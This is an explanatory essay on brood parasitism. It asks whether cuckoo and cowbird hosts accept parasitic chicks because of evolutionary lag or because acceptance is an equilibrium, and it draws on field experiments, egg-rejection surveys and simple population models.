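# Why cuckoo hosts accept parasitic chicks: evolutionary lag or equilibrium

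## How a cuckoo chick gets raised, and why it is a puzzle

Brood parasites are animals that leave their eggs for another animal, the host, to raise. Dearborn and Lichtenstein (2002) put them at one percent of the world's bird species. According to a 2024 overview in Knowable Magazine, at least 100 bird species are brood parasites, and the habit evolved separately at least seven times. Host species are far more numerous because many parasites use several of them. The same overview reports that more than a sixth of all bird species sometimes care for chicks that are not their own.

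The common cuckoo (*Cuculus canorus*) lays in the nests of small songbirds such as warblers, pipits, wagtails and dunnocks. Its chick destroys the host's brood soon after hatching, and the hosts then feed the chick until it is several times their own size. Some of these hosts throw odd-looking eggs out of their nests but still keep the chick. Biologists have two broad explanations for this. The first, evolutionary lag, is that a defence against the chick would benefit the hosts but has not yet arisen or spread. The second, evolutionary equilibrium, is that a defence would harm the hosts more than it helped them, so they do better by continuing to accept the chick.

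### One nest, from laying to fledging

*Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how cuckoos lay in the nests of reed warblers (*Acrocephalus scirpaceus*), small brown birds of reed beds, in the English fens. The warblers lay one egg at a time, at dawn. Before they have finished laying, a female cuckoo comes to the nest in the late afternoon, when they are more likely to be away. She takes one of their eggs, lays one of her own in its place and leaves, all in less than ten seconds. She lays about eight eggs in a season. Each female tends to favour one host species, and her eggs resemble that host's eggs to varying degrees.

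The cuckoo's egg needs one day less incubation than the warblers' eggs, so it hatches first. The naked, blind hatchling heaves the host's eggs, and any chicks that have hatched, over the rim of the nest. Davies says this happens within a few hours of hatching. In the nests of the great reed warbler, a larger relative, cuckoo chicks start evicting about two days after hatching on average, and the urge usually fades by day five, according to *Egg Eviction Imposes a Recoverable Cost of Virulence in Chicks of a Brood Parasite* (Anderson, Moskát and colleagues, 2009).

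Evicting the host's eggs is hard work for a newly hatched bird, and Anderson and colleagues measured how it affects the chick's growth. At a site in Hungary, they left the host eggs in 21 parasitised nests and removed them from 17 others. The chicks that had to evict eggs were about 2.4 g lighter than the others on days 3 to 5 and about 4.8 g lighter on days 6 to 8. They had caught up by the time they were ready to leave the nest, when chicks in both groups weighed roughly 85 g. Hosts typically abandon a clutch that consists of a single foreign egg, so the mother cuckoo leaves the eviction to the chick instead of clearing the nest herself when she lays.

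From then on the warblers have one nestling. They feed it in the nest for about 20 days, compared with 11 to 14 for their own young, and for another two weeks after it fledges. By the end it weighs about six times as much as either warbler.

A reed warbler pair lays four eggs on average. The cuckoo takes one and her chick destroys the other three, so the pair raises none of its own young and spends about five weeks feeding the cuckoo chick. The warblers can save most of their clutch by removing the cuckoo's egg in time. Rejecting the chick after it has cleared the nest saves none of the clutch, but it would spare them the remaining weeks of work and, if it is early enough in the summer, leave time for another brood. Hosts therefore gain less from recognising a chick than from recognising an egg, though a pair with time to start again would still seem to have a good deal to gain.

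### A defence against eggs and none against chicks

Reed warblers often reject eggs that don't look like their own. When Davies and his colleague Michael Brooke put model cuckoo eggs into reed warbler nests in the 1980s, the warblers rejected poorly matching models at 69% of nests. They accepted 97% of models that matched their own eggs, but rejected about a fifth of real cuckoo eggs. They also rejected every well-matched model that appeared before they had started their own clutch, and when the experimenters put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection of well-matched eggs rose to 56%.

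Rejecting odd eggs looks like an adaptation to cuckoos in particular. Some songbirds are unsuitable hosts because they nest in holes that a cuckoo cannot enter, or feed their young on seeds, which do not suit a cuckoo chick. Davies reports that these species reject few odd eggs, if any.

A cuckoo chick is much easier to spot than a well-matched egg, at least to a human eye. Its mouth is a brighter red than the mouths of the host's young, and it soon grows larger than any warbler chick could. Yet Davies found that hosts of the common cuckoo which reject poorly matching eggs never reject the cuckoo chick. The chick needs no special trick to be accepted, since the same hosts accept any foreign nestling that an experimenter places in the nest. The evolutionary biologist Rosalyn Gloag, speaking to Knowable Magazine, described the rule birds usually use to recognise their young as "Is it my nest?"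 In *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds*, Grim (2006) started from the question of why hosts defend against parasitic eggs but not nestlings. Some hosts of Australian cuckoos do reject chicks, which shocked the researchers who discovered it.

An older version of the question concerns the egg. In *The Natural History of Selborne* (1789), the naturalist Gilbert White agreed with a correspondent that it was a wonder the dunnock, which he called the hedge-sparrow, would sit on a cuckoo egg so out of proportion to its own. He supposed that animals have very little idea of size, colour or number. This still fairly describes the dunnock's behaviour. Its own eggs are plain turquoise blue and the cuckoo's are pale brown with dense spots, yet in experiments the dunnock showed no rejection. White's guess fails as a general explanation, because experiments that Davies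 reviews show other small songbirds learning what their own eggs look like and rejecting eggs that differ in background colour, spotting or size. Poor eyesight therefore does not explain why a reed warbler that can reject a foreign egg accepts a cuckoo chick.

### Chicks that evict and chicks that share

The common cuckoo is called an evicting parasite because its chick pushes the host's eggs or young out of the nest. Honeyguides, a family of mostly African birds, have hatchlings that kill their nestmates with hooks on their bills. Other parasites grow up beside the host's young. These include cowbirds, which parasitise a wide range of songbirds in the Americas, the great spotted cuckoo, which uses magpies and crows, and the *Vidua* finches of Africa. The parasite in such a nest often hatches first. In the crow nests described in *Formal comment to Soler et al*, great spotted cuckoo chicks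 hatched on average 2.3 days before the first crow chick.

Whether a parasitic chick evicts its nestmates or shares the nest with them seems to depend mainly on food. Rebecca Kilner, who worked on cuckoos with Davies in Cambridge, discusses this in an interview with Hari Sridhar (2017), *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*. Her field experiments with Joah Madden and Mark Hauber showed that host young can help a cowbird chick by drawing more food to the nest. A common cuckoo is much larger than its hosts, and Kilner thinks it would probably starve if it had to share. The cowbird still has to compete for the food. In the *Knowable* overview, Rafaela Vitti Ferneda describes pale-breasted thrushes feeding shiny cowbird chicks sooner and more often than their own, perhaps because the cowbirds begged harder. Dearborn and Lichtenstein connect this kind of begging to kinship. A chick that begs greedily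 among its siblings indirectly harms itself by taking food from relatives, whereas a parasite normally has no relatives in the nest.

Hosts of a parasite that shares the nest can often still raise some of their own young, and they see their own chicks next to the foreign one. Hosts of a parasite that evicts its nestmates lose their whole brood and see only the parasite. A parent that tried to learn what its young look like would therefore learn something quite different in each case, and models of chick recognition depend on this difference. In line with this, Davies notes that parasitic chicks are more likely to look like the host's young when they grow up beside them than when they grow up alone.

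### What keeps the hosts feeding

Even after its hosts accept it, a cuckoo chick would starve if they brought only as much food as one warbler nestling needs. Reed warblers bring a lone cuckoo about as much food as they bring an average brood of their own. In *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls that mimic a brood*, Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) investigated how a single chick gets its hosts to bring this much.

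Researchers first tested whether a cuckoo chick's size alone explains how fast its hosts feed it. They replaced the brood in reed warbler nests with a single blackbird or song thrush chick of the same mass as a cuckoo. The warblers fed this chick at about the rate for one warbler chick, which is lower than the rate for a cuckoo, so size alone does not explain the cuckoo's higher rate.

Next the team tested the effect of sound. A single reed warbler nestling gives about 0.3 begging calls a second, and a whole brood gives about 3.6. A cuckoo chick gives about 5.6, in a rapid "si, si, si, si" that sounds to a human ear very like a nest full of warblers. Blackbird and thrush chicks give only about one. When the team played cuckoo begging calls through a loudspeaker beside nests that held a single blackbird or thrush chick, the warblers fed that chick as much as they would feed a cuckoo. A recording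 of a reed warbler brood had the same effect. To check that the loudspeaker was not the cause, the team also played recordings at nests with ordinary warbler broods. The calls of one warbler chick made no difference, but the calls of a cuckoo or a brood raised the feeding rate.

Cuckoo chicks do not adjust the notes of their begging calls to each host. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) compared the begging calls of four host species with those of the cuckoos that specialise on each, and found that the structure of the notes differed among the hosts but not among the cuckoos.

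The cuckoo chick calls 50% faster than the 3.6 calls a second it should need to sound like a brood. Kilner, Noble and Davies explained why in *Signals of need in parent–offspring communication and their exploitation by the common cuckoo* (1999), which drew on fieldwork at Wicken Fen in Cambridgeshire from 1996 to 1998. They measured the begging of nestlings in a makeshift laboratory, changed the size of broods in the field, and counted how often the parents brought food. From this they worked out how a chick's begging varies with its need and how parents respond to begging. Reed warbler parents respond to both the total area of the brood's open mouths, or gape, and the rate of calling. Together, the two cues give the parents a more accurate measure of need than either one alone.

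Under that rule the cuckoo is at a disadvantage, because it has one mouth where the parents expect several. Its gape also grows more slowly than its body. On the growth curves that Anderson and colleagues fitted to cuckoos in great reed warbler nests, a chick's mass more than triples between day 5 and day 14, from about 22 g to about 78 g, while the area of its gape grows by a little over a third, from about 186 to 253 square millimetres. The chick makes up the difference with its extra calling. Kilner told Sridhar that she and her colleagues had asked whether cuckoos had a special trick for extracting care or used the signals that already pass between nestlings and parents, and found that "they just tap into the existing rules".

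The chick of Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, an evicting parasite that breeds in Japan, also has only one mouth to beg with, and it compensates with a visual signal. Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging*, describe a gape-coloured patch of skin on the chick's wing. The chick shows the patch to its foster parents as they arrive with food, so that it appears to have more than one open mouth. Tanaka, Morimoto and Ueda (2005), in *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition by hosts*, found that the patch and gape are very similar in colour. The patch looks less like a gape in shape, but the nest is dark. Live Science's *Murder and Deceit* reported that chicks got less food when the researchers painted the patch black.

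### Is the chick a supernormal stimulus?

A popular explanation for all this feeding is that the cuckoo chick is a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural one. In experiments that Davies cites, herring gulls responded to such a cue, preferring a model egg slightly larger and more finely speckled than their own. By analogy, a small bird might be unable to resist putting food in the cuckoo's huge red mouth.

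Experiments have not shown that a red mouth makes hosts bring more food. In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, Noble and colleagues (1999) reddened the mouths of some robin, dunnock and reed warbler nestlings. The parents gave them no more food than their unreddened nestmates. Changing the gape colour of whole reed warbler broods did not affect the feeding rate either. The blackbird and thrush experiment had already shown that size alone does not explain how much food hosts bring a cuckoo chick.

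The total amount of food is even harder to reconcile with the idea that hosts can't resist the chick. Reed warblers feed a cuckoo at the same rate as an ordinary brood, but they can work harder, at least for a while, and they do so when an experimenter enlarges their brood. A chick that overrode their normal restraint should push them towards that higher rate. Davies suggests that the chick may not benefit from begging for more, since it would then depend on a rate that its hosts have not evolved to sustain.

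The role of visual cues is not fully settled. In *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011) object that the earlier experiments ignored how birds see. Birds see ultraviolet light, so a mouth reddened to suit a human eye may lack what matters to a warbler. They modelled how a bird would see the mouth and wing patch of the hawk-cuckoo chick and those of the chicks of its host, the red-flanked bluetail. The parasite's signals were more visible than the host chicks' and reflected more ultraviolet. A supernormal effect is therefore possible in this species, but the study did not test whether this difference makes hosts respond more strongly. Its measurements also concern the hawk-cuckoo, so they do not support the claim about the common cuckoo's red gape.

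Bird species respond differently to cuckoo begging calls. Red-winged blackbirds, a North American species, fed more when they heard common cuckoo calls, but barn swallows fed less. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played recordings at swallow nests in north-eastern China, using 17 nests in 2019, 28 in 2021 and up to 48 in 2023. Male swallows fed less often during cuckoo calls than during silence or swallow calls, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Females did the same when the recorded cuckoos had been raised by oriental reed warblers, the usual local host. The cuckoo recordings were somewhat quieter than the swallow ones, which weakens that comparison, but low volume cannot explain why males also fed less than during silence. The calls therefore don't work on every parent bird, and they seem to be tuned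 to the hosts that cuckoos normally use.

Whether the cuckoo chick counts as supernormal depends on the comparison. It is supernormal next to a single warbler nestling, calling at nearly twenty times the rate. But warbler parents ordinarily feed a whole brood, and compared with a brood the chick's visual signal is weak, its vocal signal is strong, and it gets about the normal amount of food per hour. It clearly exceeds a brood only in the time it spends in the nest, which is about a week longer.

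### Why they feed it, and why selection has not stopped them

The experiments on gapes and calls show what immediately triggers the feeding. A reed warbler feeds whatever is in its nest, at a rate that depends on how much open mouth it sees and how much calling it hears. This works well in an unparasitised nest, because the warbler's own chicks beg more when they need more food.

A warbler that refused to raise the cuckoo chick would save itself weeks of work, and if its descendants inherited the refusal, the habit ought to spread. Calling the chick irresistible does not explain why this hasn't happened, because warblers presumably vary in how strongly they respond, and those that resisted would seem to leave more young. Kilner told Sridhar in 2016 that nobody yet knew exactly why reed warblers do not reject cuckoo chicks, though she thought the problem was closer to a solution.

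Whether refusal would spread depends on a balance between two kinds of nest. Let *p* be the parasitism rate, the share of host nests that receive a parasitic egg. Let *b* be what a rejecting host gains over an accepting one, on average, when its nest is parasitised. Let *c* be what it loses, on average, when its nest is not, above all through false rejection, which means removing its own egg or chick by mistake. Rejecting pays when

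*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*). If hosts never made mistakes, *c* would be zero and any parasitism at all would favour rejection. For a chick that has already evicted the brood, *b* is smaller than it is for an egg, so the same risk of error calls for a higher parasitism rate before rejecting pays.

Under evolutionary lag, hosts accept parasitic chicks even though rejecting them would be beneficial. Davies gives two possible reasons. The host population may lack the genetic variation needed for rejection to evolve. Or the variation may exist, but so few nests are parasitised each year that selection takes a very long time to replace acceptors with rejectors. In both cases, hosts should evolve to reject the chicks given enough time.

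In an evolutionary equilibrium, hosts accept parasites because, at current rates of parasitism and error, a tendency to reject would lose them more young than it saved. Acceptance is still ruinous for a pair with a cuckoo in its nest. But most pairs in most years have none, and the young they would lose by mistakenly rejecting their own would outnumber those saved in parasitised nests. Acceptance can then last indefinitely if conditions stay the same. If parasitism became more common, or hosts became better at telling their own young from a parasite, rejection could begin to spread. Davies expected to find both lag and equilibrium in nature, and the explanation may differ between eggs and chicks even within one species.

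## The case for lag: the defence has not had time to evolve

Most of the evidence for evolutionary lag comes from experiments with eggs. Biologists have put painted eggs in the nests of dozens of species, and they can find out within a week whether a host keeps the egg. The best-known experiments concern the brown-headed cowbird, the only brood parasite widespread in North America. The host's own young often starve when they share a nest with a cowbird chick.

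### Species that nearly always accept and species that nearly always reject

In *An experimental and teleonomic investigation of avian brood parasitism* (1975), Rothstein described experiments at 640 nests of 43 North American species. He cast eggs in plaster, painted them to look like a cowbird's and added one to each nest, usually removing a host egg as a female cowbird does. He counted an egg as accepted if it was still in the nest and undamaged after five days, and the nest was still in use.

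The species fell into two groups, which Rothstein called rejecters and accepters. Gray catbirds rejected the egg at 50 of 53 nests and eastern kingbirds at all 33. Red-winged blackbirds accepted it at 89 of 92 nests and yellow warblers at all 16. In a later paper on the cedar waxwing, Rothstein gave average rejection rates of 96% for six rejecter species and 13.5% for twelve accepter species, and no species had a rate between 43% and 87%.

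The birds rejected artificial cowbird eggs because of how they looked, not because they were made of plaster. Catbirds kept artificial catbird eggs at all five nests where Rothstein tried them. American robins rejected artificial cowbird eggs at 44 of 45 nests but kept robin-coloured artificial eggs at six of seven. Before these experiments, ornithologists knew of only two species that regularly rejected cowbird eggs, because a rejecter usually removes the egg before anyone sees it.

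Rothstein then looked for what separated accepter species from rejecters. Cowbirds hardly ever use nine of the 23 accepter species that he tested at two or more nests, so those nine have no reason to reject. Among the other 14, the rejection rate did not depend on how often cowbirds parasitised the species or on how much harm they did. A few accepters, such as the song sparrow, lay eggs that resemble a cowbird's, but most do not. Some accepters may be too small to remove a cowbird egg, so Rothstein gave four accepter species miniature cowbird eggs that they could easily have lifted. The birds kept these eggs at 52 of 60 nests.

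The eastern phoebe's acceptance of cowbird eggs is the hardest to explain. Its nests are easy to find and cowbirds often use them. Its eggs take 15 or 16 days to hatch, compared with 11 or 12 for a cowbird's, and young phoebes almost never survive once a cowbird hatches. Phoebes are able to eject the egg, since one removed an artificial egg much larger than a cowbird's. Yet they accepted the cowbird egg at 47 of 50 nests. Rothstein concluded that, by chance, the genetic variation that selection requires might have appeared in the rejecter species but not yet in the phoebe.

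Rothstein reached that conclusion by elimination, so it could be wrong if he missed an alternative. In 1975 he did not measure the harm that rejection does to a host through mistakes and broken eggs. According to Davies, Rothstein returned to the question in 1982 and found that, even after he allowed for the likely harm, many cowbird hosts still seemed to do worse by accepting than they would by rejecting.

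### How fast a rejection gene can spread

Rothstein estimated the advantage of rejecting as

(*R* − *A*) × *p* / *R*

where *R* is the number of young that a rejecting pair raises from a parasitised nest, *A* is the number that an accepting pair raises from one, and *p* is the parasitism rate. The result is zero if parasites are absent or harmless, and one if only rejecters leave any offspring. The formula ignores the losses that rejecters suffer through mistakes in unparasitised nests, so it gives an upper limit.

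Suppose cowbirds parasitise 30% of a host's nests, and a rejecting pair raises three young from a parasitised nest while an accepting pair raises one. The advantage of rejecting is (3 − 1) × 0.3 / 3, or 0.2. Accepters then raise 80 young for every 100 raised by the same number of rejecters, so the ratio of rejecters to accepters grows by a factor of 1.25 each generation. If one bird in 10,000 rejects at the start, this ratio has to grow about 990,000-fold before 99 birds in 100 reject, which takes 62 generations.

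The same arithmetic gives much longer times for a cuckoo host. Davies puts the parasitism rate of reed warblers across Britain at 6%, and a pair that accepts the cuckoo's egg loses its whole brood. The example below assumes that a warbler that rejects the chick recovers a quarter of a normal brood, on average, by nesting again. All three cases assume a single gene that parents pass on faithfully, a constant parasitism rate and no mistakes.

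| Case | Advantage of rejecting | Generations from 1 in 10,000 to 1% | Generations from 1% to 99% | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cowbird host rejects egg (30% parasitism) | 20% | 21 | 41 | 62 |
| Cuckoo host rejects egg (6% parasitism) | 6% | 75 | 150 | 225 |
| Cuckoo host rejects chick (6% parasitism) | 1.6% | 290 | 580 | 870 |

The early stage is slow because there are so few rejecters for selection to favour. With an advantage of 6%, the share of rejecters rises by about six birds in a million in the first generation, compared with 1.5 birds in a hundred per generation when half the population rejects. A biologist who tested the host at any time in the first 75 generations would probably call it a pure accepter.

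A new gene may also disappear by chance before selection can spread it. The first bird to carry it may lose its nest to a weasel or a storm, however well it deals with foreign eggs. By a standard approximation, a single new mutation's chance of surviving this early period is about twice its advantage. A gene with a 6% advantage would therefore be lost about 88% of the time, and one with a 1.6% advantage about 97% of the time. Rothstein argued more generally that a rejection gene may need strong selection to escape chance loss while it is rare.

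A defence cannot start to evolve without the right mutation. Small populations produce fewer mutations, and Rothstein thought this might matter for Kirtland's warbler, which numbered about 400 birds when he wrote. He also pointed out that a bird either ejects an egg or leaves it in the nest. If ejection depends on several genes, a bird with only some of them gains nothing, so selection cannot build up the set one gene at a time. This is speculative, since nobody knew how many genes were involved.

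Parasites can lack variation too. The rufescent prinia, a small Asian songbird, lays four types of egg, but in southern China biologists have found only two of them among the eggs of its parasite, the plaintive cuckoo. The genetic model in *How can distinct egg polymorphism be maintained in the rufescent prinia* implies that this state cannot be an equilibrium, because cuckoos that laid either of the missing types would spread if a mutation produced them.

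The table also shows how lag could explain why one host might reject eggs but accept chicks. Rejecting a chick brings a smaller gain, so that defence arises and spreads more slowly. Rothstein himself expected few defences against chicks for a different reason. He cited a 1965 argument by the biologists Hamilton and Orians that feeding a begging nestling is so valuable to a parent that selection can hardly weaken the response. But that argument is about what a parent would lose by responding less to begging, and it would hold however much time the hosts had.

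### A snapshot of hosts at different stages

Rejection's rapid spread could also explain why Rothstein found so few species with intermediate rates of rejection. With an advantage of 20%, rejecters go from 10% to 90% of the population in about 20 generations. That is a short time in the history of a species, so a survey would find most hosts either before the change or after it.

Davies and Brooke published similar experiments on European birds in 1989. A chart in *New models in avian host-brood parasitism* (1998) shows that six of their 13 species rejected between 48% and 71% of eggs unlike their own, a range in which Rothstein had found no species. Davies and Brooke suggested that these hosts were partway through a slow change from accepting foreign eggs to rejecting them. Cuckoos parasitise a smaller share of nests than cowbirds usually do, so selection for rejection is weaker and the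 change takes longer.

Davies later combined the results for 51 cowbird hosts and 58 cuckoo hosts. He counted a species as an accepter if it rejected fewer than a quarter of the eggs that did not match its own, and as intermediate if it rejected between a quarter and three-quarters. Accepters made up 53% of the cowbird hosts and 26% of the cuckoo hosts. Only five cowbird hosts were intermediate, compared with 17 cuckoo hosts. According to the lag hypothesis, cowbird hosts include more accepters because cowbirds have only recently reached many of them.

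The comparison is rough, as Davies acknowledged. Researchers used different model eggs for different hosts, and a single average for a species hides differences between its populations. Still, the differences between species are at least partly real, because the rates for 16 species tested in both Britain and Norway agreed well.

Davies and Brooke also found that a host species' rejection rate was unrelated to how often cuckoos parasitised it or how well it could eject an egg. The dunnock is parasitised about as often as hosts that reject cuckoo eggs, yet it rejects none. If every host had already evolved the best response to its present conditions, rejection rates should be related to parasitism and ejection ability. But difficulty ejecting an egg is only one disadvantage of rejection. A host may also mistake its own eggs for a cuckoo's, and Davies and Brooke had no measure of how often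 each species would do so.

### Rising rejection in Japan and Spain

If the lag hypothesis is right, a host that has just come into contact with a parasite should accept at first and reject more as the years pass. Biologists have observed two hosts in which this seems to have happened.

In Japan the common cuckoo recently began to parasitise the azure-winged magpie, apparently for the first time. Fugo Takasu, Hiroshi Nakamura and others reported in 1993 that rejection had risen over about a decade as parasitism increased. In Spain, Manuel Soler, Anders Møller and colleagues studied magpies parasitised by the great spotted cuckoo. Parasitism rose from 40% to 60% of nests over nine years, and Davies reports that the magpies' rejection of non-matching eggs rose by 28%.

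Both changes are in the direction that lag predicts, but the researchers did not show that either was inherited. They inferred this from the rise in rejection across the population, which learning could also produce. More magpies would have met cuckoos in the later years, and hosts can become more likely to reject eggs after an encounter. Experiments on American robins in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* and observations in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* indicate this effect.

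The speed of the Spanish change does not settle the matter. If half the nests were parasitised and parasitised pairs that accepted lost three-quarters of their brood, rejecters would have an advantage of 37.5%, enough to take them from 30% of the population to more than 70% in four generations. Selection could thus produce a large change in about a decade where parasitism is this heavy, but it could hardly do so at the rates that most cuckoo hosts experience.

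Gene flow, the movement of genes between populations when birds disperse, could also explain the increase in rejection. Rejecters may have moved in from districts where cuckoos had used magpies for longer. The increase would then be inherited, but the defence would have evolved elsewhere. Gene flow can also hold a defence back if birds from areas without parasites keep bringing in genes for acceptance. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether young birds with no experience of cuckoos reject more than their predecessors did, and where their parents came from.

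Comparisons between populations have the same weakness. Wagtails and pipits in Iceland, where cuckoos do not parasitise them, reject fewer odd eggs than their relatives elsewhere. Davies and Brooke first attributed this to a genetic difference. Davies later acknowledged that individual flexibility might explain it, because unparasitised reed warblers also reject fewer odd eggs than parasitised ones nearby.

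### Old and new hosts of the cowbird

The cowbird's spread across North America allows a different kind of test. Cowbirds feed in short grass, and before European settlement they lived mainly on the Great Plains. As settlers cleared the eastern forests over the last two hundred years or so, cowbirds spread and met many new hosts. In 1965 Harold Mayfield proposed that grassland birds should have better defences than forest birds, because they have lived with cowbirds for longer.

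Rothstein's first test of this idea gave it little support. All his rejecter species bred on the Great Plains, but so did most of his accepters. Two typical grassland birds, the eastern meadowlark and the vesper sparrow, were accepters, though he had tested only three or four nests of each. The best evidence in Mayfield's favour was that nobody had found a wood warbler that ejected cowbird eggs, and many wood warblers live in forests.

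A larger comparison by Hosoi and Rothstein, which Davies discusses, found stronger rejection in old hosts from grassland and scrub than in new hosts from forest, even after allowing for how much of its brood each species loses to a cowbird. Among the old hosts, larger species, which lose fewer young, rejected less, but the new hosts showed no such relation between losses and rejection. Davies thought this was perhaps the most convincing evidence for lag, because only the old hosts seemed to have had time to adjust their defences to their losses.

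Learning explains this pattern less easily than it explains the rise in Spain, because it would have to make desertion related to losses in old hosts but not in new ones. Still, the inherited difference is only inferred from comparing species, and forest birds differ from grassland birds in more than their history with cowbirds. The study also dealt with nest desertion, and in 1975 Rothstein had doubted that desertion was a defence against cowbirds at all. Birds desert their nests for many reasons, including visits by people, and forest and grassland species may differ in how readily they do so.

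Lag can also cause a defence to outlast the parasitism that produced it. *Brood parasitism and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos* reports strong rejection in three bunting species that cuckoos now seldom use, and gives past parasitism as one possible reason. Peer (2004), in *Fate of grackle (Quiscalus spp.) defenses in the absence of brood parasitism*, found that most grackle species had kept their egg rejection without being parasitised. If rejection substantially reduced breeding success in unparasitised nests, selection should have removed it. The exception is the common grackle, which accepted the foreign egg at 62 of 70 nests in Rothstein's experiments. Its eggs vary greatly within a clutch, so a grackle that rejected odd-looking eggs might often throw out its own. If this species did lose the defence, the loss fits the equilibrium account.

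### Does lag explain too much?

The main objection to lag is that it can explain any case of acceptance. Its supporters can say that a host with a short history of parasitism has not had time to evolve a defence, and that a host with a long history still lacks the right mutation. Takasu (1999), in *The role of theoretical models explaining the relationships between brood parasites*, agreed that missing variation was the simplest explanation for accepter species, but wanted biologists to look for more detailed explanations before settling on it.

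Supporters of lag can reply that their account predicts which hosts should accept and how their behaviour should change. New hosts should accept more often than old hosts that suffer the same harm. Where parasitism continues, rejection should rise, and faster where parasites do more damage. The cowbird comparison fits the first prediction, and the changes recorded in Japan and Spain are in the predicted direction. Davies suggested a further test using the separate lines of common cuckoo that favour different hosts. If lag is right, the youngest lines should have the least discriminating hosts and lay eggs that match their hosts' eggs least well.

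This reply works better for slow spread than for missing variation. If acceptance depends on whether a mutation has appeared, acceptance could turn up in any host, old or new. Takasu proposed a test of the missing-variation version. If it is right, a host's level of defence should be unrelated to how much parasitism makes rejection worthwhile. If the hosts that reject are those that need only a little parasitism, equilibrium is the better explanation. He noted that rejecter species tend to be larger than accepters, and that larger birds may lose less from defence. Rothstein had also noticed that his rejecters had large bills, but he explained this differently. Even a clumsy first attempt at ejection may work for a bird with a big bill, so the habit could start more easily in such a species.

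Lag is hardest to defend for hosts that cuckoos have parasitised for a long time. The dunnock was already raising cuckoos when Gilbert White wrote about it in 1789. If a small songbird's generation lasts one or two years, about 120 to 240 generations have passed since then. If one dunnock in 10,000 had carried a rejection gene with a 6% advantage at that time, the gene would be common by now. Lag could still explain why dunnocks accept cuckoos if the true advantage is much smaller or the gene never became established, but neither has been shown.

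### Models in which both occur

The calculations above hold the parasitism rate constant. In nature it should fall as rejection spreads, since parasites can reproduce only in the nests of hosts that accept. Takasu and colleagues built this feedback into a model in 1993. The model has one parasite species and one host species. Hosts inherit either acceptance or rejection, and rejection improves their breeding success only when parasites exceed a certain density.

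At first, every host accepts. Unless hosts are scarce, parasites multiply past the density at which rejection becomes advantageous. If no rejecter exists by then, the hosts are in evolutionary lag. Once a mutation or an immigrant introduces rejection, the trait spreads quickly because parasites are common. The parasites then have fewer nests to breed in, and their numbers fall. Rejection stops spreading when parasite density falls to the level at which accepters and rejecters do equally well. Some hosts still accept, and this remaining acceptance is an equilibrium. Where hosts are more abundant, a larger share of them end up rejecting, but never all of them.

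Takasu extended the model to a parasite with many hosts in *Why do all host species not show defense against avian brood parasitism*, published in 1998. Each host species has its own threshold density of parasites above which selection favours rejection. Species with the lowest thresholds evolve complete rejection, which keeps the parasite too scarce for selection to favour rejection in the species with the highest thresholds. At equilibrium, every host species either always rejects or never rejects, except for one that may show a mix of the two.

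The pattern of rejection rates fits both lag and equilibrium, which weakens an argument for lag. A rapid spread of rejection would produce Rothstein's two groups, but Takasu's model predicts the same groups at equilibrium for a generalist such as the cowbird. The intermediate rates among European hosts could also be an equilibrium. Each line of cuckoos specialises on one host, so each host should settle at its own mixture of accepters and rejecters, depending on how abundant the host is.

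The models also differ on how long rejection takes to spread. Davies and Brooke had calculated that it would take several thousand years in a cuckoo host at a constant rate of parasitism. In the 1993 model it took less than several hundred years, because parasites are most common when rejection is new. Takasu inferred that most cuckoo hosts are near equilibrium, unless parasitism or population sizes are observably changing. He considered lag more plausible in the cowbird's hosts, many of which have a short history with it. However, his times start when a rejecter is already present, so they exclude however long a host might wait for one to appear. He also treated behaviour as genetically fixed, though he expected the main results to hold if individuals could adjust.

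In *Coevolution of an avian host and its brood parasite*, Servedio and Lande model hosts that compare the eggs in a clutch and may discard an unusual one. The appearance of host and cuckoo eggs can evolve, as well as the hosts' rule for discarding eggs. The two species reach a stable state in which the cuckoo's egg imperfectly matches the host's, the host's egg has shifted slightly away from the cuckoo's, and hosts discriminate only weakly. On the way there, the cuckoo's match usually evolves faster and further than the host's response. Servedio and Lande took the model as evidence for both accounts, because weak discrimination can persist at equilibrium and a host that has not yet reached equilibrium can lag behind its cuckoo.

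## The case for equilibrium: rejecting eggs risks rejecting one's own

A songbird's own eggs vary in appearance. One may be darker than the rest or have fewer spots, and a well-matched cuckoo egg may stand out no more than that. A host that removes the oddest egg will therefore sometimes remove its own. According to the equilibrium account, a host can do better by keeping some foreign eggs than by taking this risk, at least where cuckoos are scarce.

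### Where to set the threshold

A host's acceptance threshold is how different from its own an egg must look before the host rejects it. A threshold can separate the host's eggs from the cuckoo's without mistakes only if the two never look alike. Otherwise, a stricter threshold, which tolerates only smaller differences, leads the host to accept fewer cuckoo eggs but reject more of its own.

Kern Reeve worked out this trade-off for animals in general in 1989. The best threshold depends on how often an animal meets each kind of object and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Ten years later, Miguel Rodríguez-Gironés and Arnon Lotem analyzed the host's problem with signal detection theory, which was developed to pick out radar signals from noise.

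Rejecting begins to pay, as before, when the parasitism rate passes *c* / (*b* + *c*), where *b* is a rejecting host's average gain in a parasitised nest and *c* its average loss in an unparasitised one. Each of these is a chance multiplied by an amount. Let *h* be the chance that a host rejects a foreign egg in its nest, and *G* the number of young it gains by doing so, so that *b* is *hG*. Let *f* be the chance that it makes a false rejection in an unparasitised nest, and *L* the number of young it then loses, so that *c* is *fL*. The break-even parasitism rate is then

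*p*\* = *fL* / (*hG* + *fL*)

A hypothetical host rejects 70% of foreign eggs, saving three young each time. It also wrongly rejects one of its own eggs in 30% of unparasitised nests, losing one young each time. The parasitism rate above which rejection saves more young than it loses, *p*\*, is then 0.3 / (2.1 + 0.3), or 12.5%. If the host makes this mistake in only 3% of unparasitised nests, *p*\* falls to 0.03 / (2.1 + 0.03), or about 1.4%. Many cuckoo hosts have parasitism rates between these two figures, so the case for equilibrium depends heavily on how often real hosts reject their own eggs.

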